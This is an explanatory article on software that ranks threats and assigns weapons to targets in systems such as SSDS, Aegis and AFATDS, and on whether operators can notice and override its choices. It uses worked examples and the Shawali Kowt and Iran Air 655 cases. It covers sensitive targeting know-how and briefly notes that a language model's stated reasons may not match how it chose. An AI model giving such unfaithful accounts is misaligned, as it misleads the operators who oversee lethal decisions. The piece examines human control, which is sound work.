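# Can operators understand and override software that selects weapons and targets?

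## What does it mean for software to select a weapon or a target?

Armed forces use software to detect objects in sensor data, classify them, rank them by danger, match weapons to them and, in some systems, fire. The practice is about seventy years old. SAGE, the network that directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s, used reports from radars around the country's edge to track aircraft and showed its operators which defences could reach them. The operators then gave the order. Work (2021) recounts in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that SAGE could later send updates directly to the firing units. Many weapons since then have used software to carry out actions as well as recommend them. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on whether operators can tell what the software has chosen and stop it when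 the choice is wrong.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a US amphibious ship, which carries marines, is off a hostile coast when someone ashore launches an anti-ship missile at it. The ship has the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), software that connects its radars, weapons and displays. The missile comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away at 300 metres per second, so it will reach the ship in 80 seconds (the figures are invented).

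A ship's radar detects an incoming missile. A receiver that listens for electronic signals may also pick up the missile's own radar, and the software merges these detections into one track, a running record of a single object's number, position, speed and assigned identity. To identify the object, the ship sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. It gets no reply, which is suspicious but proves little, since an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder might not answer either. The object's speed, height and heading suggest a missile, so the software marks the track as hostile. It then ranks the track against everything else in the air by the danger each object poses to the ship, a step engineers call threat evaluation.

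The next step is to choose a weapon to hit the missile. SSDS connects several, including the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, the Rolling Airframe Missile and a 20-millimetre Gatling gun, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Choosing among them is called weapon-target pairing. A US Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, defines this as the process that assigns a threat to a particular weapon subsystem, and provides for doing it manually, semiautomatically or automatically. Someone then approves the engagement, the weapon fires, and the crew or the software assesses the result. If the missile is still coming, a weapon must be chosen again, with less time left.

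Software can do almost all of this. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes SSDS as correlating detections, identifying and prioritising threats, and speeding up the assignment of weapons. SSDS then either shows the operator a "recommend engage" display or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the missile's radar or launches decoys by itself. The exception is approval, which software cannot give on a person's behalf. A designer or a crew can only remove that step.

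A planned strike on a building follows the same sequence over hours or days, with a decision-support system (software that recommends targets, weapons or plans for a person to approve) in place of the ship's combat computer. US forces often divide the sequence into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that a weapon's autonomy should be described separately for each function in this sequence, because the same degree of automation carries different risks in different functions. They worry much less about software that tracks a target a person has identified than about software that finds a target for a person to track.

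### Who selects the target

The most widely used categories come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). They depend on one step of the sequence, target selection.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A human chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous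 weapon finds its own target after a human activates it.

Under these definitions, a system's classification does not depend on whether a person or software chooses the weapon. Software could make every weapon-target pairing on a ship, and the system would still count as semi-autonomous as long as a person had picked the targets.

The meaning of "selected" is also somewhat flexible. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon pick the individual targets within it. The CBU-105, a bomb that US aircraft dropped in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small submunitions over an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet, and each uses its own sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. The Department of Defense regards such a weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. A type of tank is too broad to count as a specific target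 group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected them.

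Much of the public debate instead uses the term "loop". The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" with full autonomy. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human on the loop will engage, while one with a human in the loop will not.

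A finer scale comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, separates five arrangements:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a restricted time to veto.
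5. A program selects the target and attacks without a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept the scale but reworded the fourth level so that a human supervises the program and retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack. Their wording makes this power explicit but no longer mentions that time is restricted, and the time limit may matter most to a crew under missile attack.

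### One system, several categories

SSDS is at Sharkey's third level when it recommends and at the fourth or fifth when it fires by itself. A crew moves the ship from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation by changing the mode, while the hardware, radars, ranking and pairing stay the same. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the US Navy's larger ship combat system, also have automatic modes, meant for raids too large for human operators to handle. Work notes that both can revert quickly to human control. Aegis can also be autonomous for some tracks and semi-autonomous for others. Its crews enter "doctrine statements", rules that make the computer act automatically against any track meeting certain conditions, so an operator may be in the loop for a slow aircraft to the north and on the loop for a fast one to the south.

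Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous sometimes depends on its users' policy, which can't be determined by inspecting the weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene in a mission that the drone could carry out by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. Based on that interview, Just Security concludes that users reportedly operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

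Diplomats have instead defined the weapon by what it can do. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group in Geneva agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out how broad the word "capable" is. In a network, one sensor may spot the target, another computer may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else may fire. These roles can pass from one machine to another as circumstances change, so there may be no fixed answer to which machine "selected" the target.

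Under an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a system can still count as autonomous when a person sets its target parameters, despite the objection that this person has in effect selected the target. This seems right, because a crew that tells the computer to engage anything inbound above a certain speed has described a target without having seen one. In a working paper, Sari (2026) divides the legal duty to verify targets into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and singling out the actual person or thing. The last step cannot happen until there is an actual person or thing to single out, so Sari concludes that nobody can fulfil the whole duty at the moment of switching the weapon on.

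### When advice decides

The distinction between software that recommends and software that acts matters a great deal in law and policy, but its practical effect depends on how carefully the operator examines the recommendations. Suppose the software picks wrongly in 2 cases out of 100. An operator who checks every recommendation and catches half of the errors reduces that to 1. An operator who approves everything adds a few seconds' delay but leaves the figure at 2, the same as in automatic mode.

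There is reason to expect operators to approve too many of the targets that software suggests. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the web version of Sharkey's paper, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), argues that a person who relies only on quick, unreflective thinking is highly likely to accept a target that a computer suggests. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence. People also build a coherent story from the information in front of them without noticing what is missing. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for an enemy, when a look around would have shown a wolf going after the man's goats. This argument comes from the general psychology of judgment, and how well it holds for trained crews has to be tested by experiment.

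Part of the problem would remain even with a perfectly alert operator, because the software still affects which targets the operator considers. A list of ten targets omits any others, and a ranking determines which track gets attention when there is time to look at only one. The categories of autonomy don't capture this influence. The US directive covers weapon systems, so a program that picks targets for an ordinary artillery battery may fall outside it, even if the gunners follow the program's advice closely.

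### What an override requires

A person overrides the software when they reject, change or stop what it has chosen, before or after firing. This requires four things and is impossible if any one is missing.

An operator can object to the software's pairing of a weapon with a target only if they notice it. They can easily miss a pairing that appears as one line among forty on a screen, and they cannot see one that the software never displays.

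The operator has to understand the software's choice well enough to judge whether it is wrong. Rejecting a choice blindly is no safer than approving it blindly, because a crew member who refuses to fire at a real missile has also made a mistake, possibly a worse one.

The operator needs enough time to look, think and act. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile from the opening example at least 6 kilometres from the ship. The missile reaches that distance 60 seconds after detection. An interceptor averaging 600 metres per second needs 10 seconds to get there, so it must launch by the 50th second. If the software spends 15 seconds building and identifying the track, the operator has 35 seconds left. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has less than nine seconds for each.

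The operator also needs a command that works. An order to hold fire is useless if it arrives after launch and the missile has no data link to receive it. A "cancel" button may stop one engagement but leave the automatic mode running, so that it pairs the same track with another weapon a moment later.

The four conditions conflict with one another. Understanding a choice leaves less time to act on it, and a display that highlights every choice can make the important one hard to notice. Even if each condition were independently present 90% of the time, all four would be present together only about 66% of the time. United States policy calls for clear displays and clear procedures for switching functions off. Theories of meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its use, address much the same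 conditions.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An operator can fail to notice or understand a choice in different ways, which need different remedies. The three cases below are invented.

The operator may not know what the software chose. For example, a battery guarding an airfield is in automatic mode when five drones approach. It launches five interceptors, and the screen shows "5 launched". The officer in charge assumes there is one for each drone, but only four are heading for drones. The fifth is heading for a friendly helicopter behind the drones. A display that showed which tracked object each interceptor was heading for would have revealed this.

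An operator may see what the software has selected without knowing why. Suppose the software on a frigate ranks a slow aircraft above two faster ones and recommends a missile against it. The screen shows which track and weapon the software has picked, but not that the ranking rests on height readings from one badly calibrated radar, which make the aircraft appear to be diving at the ship. The operator can't tell from the screen whether the software is wrong or has detected something the operator missed.

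The operator may also not know that the software's choice has changed. Suppose the software recommends firing at track 31. The operator checks the track's history, radios a second ship about it and is satisfied that it is hostile, then turns away for six seconds to answer the captain. In that time a new radar report arrives, and the software moves track 31 down the list and puts track 34 in its place, in the same colour and above the same "approve" button. The operator turns back and presses the button, unaware of the change. The display needed to mark the change or block approval until the operator had looked again. Further explanation of the first recommendation would not have helped, because the operator had understood it correctly.

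## How does software decide which weapon to use against which target?

Air defence software makes this choice in two stages, threat evaluation and then weapon-target pairing. Threat evaluation requires judgments about what an enemy intends to do, which are hard to turn into rules. Pairing is a well-defined mathematical problem that researchers have worked on since the 1950s. The US Army's artillery software makes a similar choice but relies more on instructions that a commander's staff enter beforehand.

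### Ranking the threats

*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a survey of software for ground-based air defence, describes two criteria for ranking aircraft: capability and intent. Capability is the damage an aircraft could do to the defended site. Software can estimate it from the size of the formation, its distance from the site, and the weapons and sensors that such aircraft carry. Intent is whether the pilot means to attack. Software has to infer it from the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, any signals from its weapon-aiming radar, and manoeuvres that resemble a known method of attack.

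Intent is much harder to assess. The evidence may be scattered over a wide area and a long time, and it comes in too many forms to list in advance. Inferring intent also requires a model of how a particular person thinks. For example, an airliner descending towards an airport next to a military base may have much the same heading and falling altitude as an attacking aircraft.

The ranking also depends on how each object was identified. In the systems that Roux and van Vuuren survey, separate software has already labelled each aircraft hostile, near hostile or unknown, and the ranking software takes those labels as given. Patriot, for example, classifies incoming objects by fixed rules, and a mistake in classification carries through to every later step.

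Some ranking rules are very simple. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) reports that air defence systems in service often still use rules such as "closest threat first". A slightly better measure is time to impact, which is distance divided by speed. A small drone 10 kilometres away at 32 metres per second will arrive in 312 seconds, while a cruise missile 40 kilometres away at 280 metres per second will arrive in 143. Ranking by time therefore puts the missile first, even though the drone is closer.

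Starý and colleagues describe a later, more elaborate design by Roux and van Vuuren that runs several models side by side and merges their results into a single threat value for each aircraft. The most sophisticated model estimates the probability that the aircraft will attack or destroy a particular site. A single value makes it easy to rank the aircraft, but it can hide disagreement between the models. If the software averaged the results of two models, for example, an aircraft that scored 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other would get the same 0.5 as an aircraft that scored 0.5 on both.

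### The assignment problem

Once the software has a value for each target, it has to decide which weapons to fire at which targets. Kline (2017), in *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, traces the mathematical version of this problem to a 1957 talk by Flood and a 1958 paper by Manne. The software looks for the assignment that minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

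where

- i numbers the types of weapon and j numbers the targets;
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, meaning the damage it could do if it survives;
- pᵢⱼ is the kill chance, the probability that one shot from weapon i destroys target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that shot;
- xᵢⱼ is the number of shots from weapon i at target j, which must be a whole number, and the total for each weapon cannot exceed its stock;
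- Πᵢ means "multiply over all the weapons" and Σⱼ means "add over all the targets".

The product is the probability that a target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying this by the target's value gives the expected damage from that target, and adding these results for all targets gives the total expected damage.

The formula multiplies the survival chances, which is correct only if the shots succeed or fail independently. If two interceptors each have a kill chance of 0.7, the formula gives the target a 9% chance of surviving both. But if only decoys ever defeat these interceptors, and a decoy that fools one always fools the other, the true figure is 30%. The formula also has no term for the possibility that the target is friendly. If a friendly aircraft is labeled hostile, the software treats it like any other target, and the better the software is at assignment, the more likely it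 is to destroy the aircraft.

### Two weapons, two targets

Suppose two targets are approaching a base. Target 1 has a value of 10 and target 2 has a value of 8. The base has two weapons with one shot each. Weapon A has a 0.8 chance of destroying target 1 and a 0.6 chance of destroying target 2. Weapon B has a 0.6 chance against target 1 and a 0.5 chance against target 2.

If A fires at target 1 and B at target 2, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6.0. If they swap targets, it is 10 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.4 = 7.2. Firing both weapons at the same target is worse, leaving 8.8 if they fire at target 1 and 11.6 if they fire at target 2. So the software pairs A with target 1 and B with target 2.

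Suppose an analyst corrects one stored figure, raising B's kill chance against target 1 from 0.6 to 0.75. The swap now leaves 10 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.4 = 5.7, which is less than 6.0, so both weapons change targets. Weapon A changes even though its own figures are the same and it is still the better weapon against both targets. B is now almost as good as A against target 1, so A's advantage makes more difference against target 2.

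Alternatively, suppose that B's figure stays at 0.6 but the software reclassifies target 2 as something more dangerous, which raises its value from 8 to 25. The original pairing now leaves 14.5 and the swap leaves 14.0, so the weapons again change targets.

| Case | A on 1, B on 2 | A on 2, B on 1 | Software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.0 | 7.2 | A on 1, B on 2 |
| B's kill chance against target 1 rises to 0.75 | 6.0 | 5.7 | A on 2, B on 1 |
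| Target 2's value rises to 25 | 14.5 | 14.0 | A on 2, B on 1 |

The choice changes abruptly at certain thresholds. Raising B's kill chance from 0.60 to 0.71 would not change the pairing, but raising it from 0.71 to 0.73 would reverse it. The choice also changes when target 2's value crosses 20, and if that value is above 30, the software would fire both weapons at target 2 and nothing at target 1.

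An operator may see only that the two weapons have swapped targets. Better test data, a typing error or a reclassified target could each cause the swap, and it would look the same on the screen. To judge whether the new pairing is right, the operator would need the target values and the kill probabilities, but may never see either.

### Exact and approximate answers

Calculating the total for every possible assignment would solve the problem, but it can take too long. If each of 20 weapons can fire at any of 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ assignments, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion per second would need more than three billion years.

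More efficient methods rule out most assignments without checking them. Kline's exact method begins by allowing fractional shots, such as half of weapon A at each target. This version is easier to solve, and no real assignment can beat its total. The program then takes the weapon-target pairing whose fraction is closest to one half, works out the best total with that shot and without it, and repeats the process in each case. It discards a case whenever the best possible total there is worse than that of a real assignment it has already found. Even so, the work can grow very quickly with the number of weapons. Kline reports that earlier exact methods could handle only about nine weapons and nine targets. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known exact method that stays fast as the problem grows.

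Large problems therefore need methods that find a good assignment quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Researchers have tried genetic algorithms, neural networks and methods modelled on ant colonies, among others. One of Kline's methods came within 6% of the best total on small problems and took 0.03 seconds or less on some of the largest problems in the literature.

A 6% loss is small compared with the uncertainty in the kill chances, but it can change which weapon fires at which target. In the example with the corrected figure, the two pairings leave 5.7 and 6.0, a difference of about 5%. A method accurate to within 6% could return either, so two good programs given the same data could recommend opposite pairings.

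The simplest approximation takes the threats one at a time, giving the best weapon to the most dangerous target and then moving on to the next. Roux and van Vuuren contrast this approach with methods that consider all the threats together. In the example with the corrected figure, target 1 is still the most valuable, so the one-at-a-time method gives it weapon A and ends up with 6.0 instead of 5.7. The defenders lose a little protection, but an operator can follow the reasoning in a few seconds.

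Kline's version is also static: all the weapons and targets are known at the start. In a real attack, more targets may arrive later, and it may be better to save a weapon for them. Laird (2016), in *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, built a ship-defence aid called Athena that plans over three time periods. It first removes pairings that are impossible because of range, time or the type of target. It then scores the rest by the threat's priority, the time available and the chance of a kill, and finds the set of pairings with the highest total score. With 4 weapons and 13 targets, it compared 312 pairings in about three seconds on an ordinary laptop. Laird envisages that a ship could run it with or without an operator in the loop. An operator in the loop might see a launcher stay idle while a target was in range, because the program was saving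 that launcher for a target predicted to matter more a minute later.

### Where the figures come from

Kill chances come from firing trials, simulations and expert judgment, and software often adjusts them for the situation. Starý and colleagues start with a basic figure for each weapon, multiply it by the weapon's suitability against that type of target, and then reduce it according to a coefficient for how difficult or dangerous the target is. In their example data, the coefficient is 0.2 for the smallest drones and 0.75 for cruise missiles. If the model reduces the figure by 40% of the coefficient, the reduction is 8% for the drone and 30% for the cruise missile. A missile with a basic kill chance of 0.7 and a suitability of 1 against both targets would then have a kill chance of 0.64 against the drone and 0.49 against the cruise missile. Reclassifying a track from one type to the other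 therefore changes every weapon's kill chance against it, and may also change the track's priority.

Other figures are policy choices. Starý and colleagues score each pairing as a weighted sum of kill chance, remaining time and cost efficiency. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in their "aggressive" profile and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in their "sustainable" one. Suppose an expensive missile scores 0.8 for kill chance and 0.2 for cost efficiency, a cheap gun scores 0.5 and 0.9, and both score 0.5 for time. The missile scores higher under the aggressive profile, by 0.65 to 0.54, and the gun scores higher under the sustainable one, by 0.66 to 0.50. An operator who doesn't know which profile is active could easily mistake a decision to save money for a judgment that the gun is the better weapon.

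Weighing several factors seems to work better than a simple rule such as attacking the closest threat first. Starý and colleagues simulated attacks by 20 drones, rockets and missiles on a defence with 15 weapons. Their method, with balanced weights for the factors, destroyed an average of 6.5 threats, compared with 5.9 for the closest-first rule. They used generic figures for weapons and threats, so a real battery might gain more or less.

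Planned strikes depend on similar tables during weaponeering, the step in which planners work out the type and number of munitions, and the fuze settings, needed for a given effect on a target. A US Air Force targeting guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists puts this step after choosing targets and before allocating forces. The planners' software combines a description of the target with data on each weapon's accuracy and its effects on different structures. For example, a fuze that delays the explosion lets a bomb pass through a roof and go off inside the building.

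The recommended number of bombs also depends on thresholds. Suppose that a commander wants a 90% chance of destroying a bunker, and each bomb has a 70% chance of destroying it. Two bombs are enough, because they give 1 − 0.3² = 91%. If an engineer lowers the figure for one bomb to 65%, two bombs give only 88%, and the software recommends three. A planner who sees "three" can't tell from that number how close two bombs came to meeting the threshold, and the third bomb may put more people nearby at risk.

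### AFATDS: the commander's guidance as rules

The US Army and Marine Corps have used the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) since the 1990s to match artillery, rockets, aircraft and naval guns to targets. In AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, a manager at Raytheon, which makes AFATDS, calls it a "rules-based expert system", meaning that much of its behaviour follows from explicit instructions.

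Many of these instructions are the commander's guidance, which staff enter before the fighting starts. The guidance ranks the most important types of target. It also specifies how and when to attack each type, what effect to aim for, and how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. AFATDS then applies this guidance automatically, according to the U.S. Army's *Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (2012).

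*AFATDS* (Boutelle and Filak, 1996) describes how the system of that name handles a report of a target. Boutelle managed the programme at the time. AFATDS moves important targets to the front of the queue, whereas older systems handled them in the order they were reported. It checks the proposed attack against a database of friendly units, boundaries and restricted areas. It then compares the available weapons by their condition, ammunition and likely effect on the target, and by any limits in the guidance, such as an instruction to conserve a unit's shells. Finally, it generates an order to fire. In tests, it processed missions in 10 to 50% of the time that Army training standards allowed.

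*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes one mission from the operator's side. An intelligence source reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile. AFATDS checks the priority list and pairs the target with a weapon, but the weapon's path would cross an air corridor. The operator sees an amber warning in an "intervention window" and presses "OK", which sends a message to the officers who coordinate with the air force. A handshake icon appears on their screen, and one of them selects it and approves or denies the request. If the request is approved, the mission goes to the firing unit.

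The amber warning concerns a conflict over airspace. It would not show the operator that AFATDS had ruled out a different weapon because of an ammunition limit someone entered the day before. Suppose the limit was meant to last until a supply convoy arrived, but nobody updated the database when it did. AFATDS will keep choosing the second-best weapon without any warning, because it is correctly applying the limit still in the database.

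Boutelle and Filak explain that operators can set the points and conditions at which a person must intervene. Operators can require a commander to approve every mission, or let missions that meet certain criteria go forward without anyone's approval. These criteria work much like the doctrine statements that Aegis crews enter. Against a target such as a Scud missile, the whole process could take seconds.

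How well the rules work depends on the quality of the data behind them. Limpert lists building a comprehensive database among Army units' common problems with digital fire control. Holiday and Sahi, in *Execution of Proper FA Technical Rehearsals*, report from the Army's National Training Center that crews who have not rehearsed properly end up frustrated and "looking at red gumballs" on the AFATDS screen. According to Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025), AFATDS was error-prone and its users had become used to working around problems. People who expect a system to malfunction may treat an important warning as one more fault.

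The Army is now replacing AFATDS with a new program, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). The 4th Infantry Division began moving all its artillery to AXS in September 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future*. The 25th Infantry Division has connected AXS to a prototype data platform that uses AI, according to the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific*. However, in December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* reported a $15.4 million contract to update AFATDS.

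### Tests of newer AI tools

Developers can also train a model on examples of good pairings of weapons and targets, or give a language model a description of the situation and ask it for options. Maven, a targeting platform that US forces already use, ranks the aircraft and other assets that could carry out a strike.

The US Air Force has tested AI tools for this work in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, held near Las Vegas in July 2025, seven teams of developers built tools to help crews match weapons to targets. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human crews produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of choosing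 a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The War Zone describes the tools only as "AI-enabled microservices", so it is unclear whether any were language models.

An optimiser could make the same mistake if its table of kill probabilities covered only clear skies, but an engineer could find the table and add an entry for cloud. A learned model may contain no separate figure for that weapon in cloud, so the engineer might have to retrain it or add an outside check.

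The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews overall, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. In the third experiment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% of the options that people produced in about 19 minutes. That experiment covered whole plans, including fuel and routes, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the officer in charge as saying that the team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or nonsensical answers.

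These results are a serious argument for using such software even if nobody can follow its reasoning. If people working alone get half of their plans wrong, a tool that gets 3% wrong could save many lives. But the tool's speed makes the remaining errors harder to find. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 97% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 180 would be invalid, and a person who checked all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

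### What an operator can inspect

Rules are usually the easiest to inspect. An operator who asks why AFATDS chose a howitzer could in principle get a short answer, such as that the target was third on the list, the rockets were restricted and the howitzer was in range. But the guidance may contain many entries from different people, and one that nobody remembers can decide the result.

An optimiser's choices are harder to explain one at a time. In the earlier example, weapon A moved to target 2 because weapon B's figures changed, so an explanation covering only A and target 2 would have omitted the cause. With 20 weapons, the reason for one pairing may involve most of the others. But every input is a definite number, so an engineer can change one and run the program again. The software can also report how much worse the next-best assignment was. If the two assignments scored 5.7 and 6.0,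 the operator would know that a small error in the data could reverse the choice.

People can vary a learned model's inputs and see how its output changes, but they can't look up the figure that decided the output. A language model can also give reasons for its choice in plain English, but these may not describe the process that produced the choice. An operator can therefore find the reasons convincing without having checked how the model chose.

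Many systems probably combine these methods. For example, a learned model might identify an object from radar data, then an optimiser might assign a weapon to it, and a set of rules might block any attack in a restricted area. An operator could then check all of the optimiser's arithmetic without knowing why the target was given a value of 25.

Operators may not be able to inspect how these systems work, even where inspection is possible in principle. Roux and van Vuuren note that their inner workings are "typically kept secret", partly because they cost so much to develop. Kill chances are also sensitive, because an enemy who knew them would know which weapons to avoid. A crew with 35 seconds to stop a missile has no time to study a table, so in practice someone else has to check the figures before the attack begins.

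## How can a target or weapon choice change without the operator noticing?

Checking the figures before an attack helps only if the software is still using those figures when someone fires. A device can return to a default value, a label can move from one object to another, a system can change mode, and an update can change how the software behaves without changing the screen. In each case the display still looks normal, so the operator has no particular reason to check again.

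### A value returns to its default

On the morning of 5 December 2001, US special forces and Afghan fighters held a hilltop at Shawali Kowt, a village north of Kandahar. Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's future president, was with them. A US Air Force controller on the ground called in a B-52 to bomb Taliban fighters who remained across a river to the south. The plane dropped a JDAM, a 2,000-pound bomb that steers itself by satellite to the coordinates it receives, but the bomb landed on the hilltop.

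*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a Washington Post report, gives the usual explanation for the deaths. The controller used a hand-held GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position in minutes and seconds for a strike by a Navy jet. Minutes later, the controller calculated it again because a B-52's crew needed it in decimal degrees. Then the receiver's battery died. When the battery was replaced, the receiver restarted showing its own location, and the controller read those coordinates to the B-52's crew.

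The receiver's screen would have looked normal, because it showed a real position in the right format. The American battalion commander told Frontline's *Friendly Fire* that the bomb fell about two kilometres short. Two kilometres north to south is about 0.02 of a degree of latitude, so the only visible sign of the error was a small change in the second decimal place.

The evidence for this account is weaker than its wide repetition suggests. Loeb's source was one unnamed senior defense official, and US Central Command, which ran the war, declined to comment. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* also relied on unnamed officials. A US Army history, ARSOF History's *Weapon of Choice*, gives the same account but attributes it to "initial indications", and it cites Loeb's article elsewhere, so it may not be independent. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command,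 told Frontline he suspected that either the ground team gave a wrong location or wrong coordinates were set in the aircraft, but he wasn't sure. In late March 2002 the military was still reviewing the strike, according to the Lawrence Journal-World (2002). By then officials had confirmed on the record that an American bomb had hit American and allied troops, but not why.

The death toll also rose after the first announcements. According to *Defense Department Report, December 5*, Pentagon officials said on the day that three Americans and five Afghans had died. The Army's history gives the Afghan toll as "at least six". But Karzai's brother and one of his bodyguards told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died, Frontline reported at least 23, and the captain of the special forces team estimated about 27. A Central Command spokesman saw no reason to dispute the figure of 25 and said,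 "We do not have good numbers." The most likely toll is three Americans and between 23 and 27 Afghans.

The official Loeb quoted called the error understandable under stress and recommended better training on what the receiver does after a battery change. Training would help, but a controller under fire would still have to remember this hidden behavior. If the receiver had restarted with the target line blank, the controller would have had to enter the target again.

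Targeting software can lose an operator's settings when it restarts. Suppose a planner sets a 300-metre no-strike zone around a clinic, and the program crashes and restarts with the standard 100 metres. The clinic is still on the map with a circle around it, and a planner who has never measured the circle may not notice that it has shrunk.

### A label moves to another object

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

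The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second. The airliner climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded altitude | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| About 06:47 | 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft |
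| About 06:50 | Climbing | Operators hear that it is an F-14 |
| About 06:52 | Passing 10,000 feet | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| Shortly after 06:53:45 | Climbing | An operator reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The label "F-14" probably came from a different aircraft's signal. Soon after take-off, an operator sent an IFF query and received a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was transmitting only in Mode III, which airliners use. The operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. This area, called the range gate, did not follow the selected aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a signal to the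 ship from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply appeared only once or possibly twice, but the crew kept the label. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, found this explanation plausible but noted that nobody could verify the signal's source.

A second label, the track number, may explain why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy, tells the story as fact. It runs roughly as follows:

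1. The Vincennes tracked the airliner under the number 4474, while the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, tracked it as 4131.
2. The ships shared their tracks over a data link. The Aegis computer recognised that both numbers belonged to one aircraft and kept 4131.
3. The computer then gave the number 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was descending towards its carrier in the Gulf of Oman.
4. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing. The answer was that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

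Merging the tracks was sensible because the screen would otherwise have shown one aircraft as two. The danger came from reusing the old number while people still remembered it. *Machine Failing*, an article on software's role in military accidents, attributes this account to research by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy officer, and treats it as possible rather than proven. It argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it reassigned a number.

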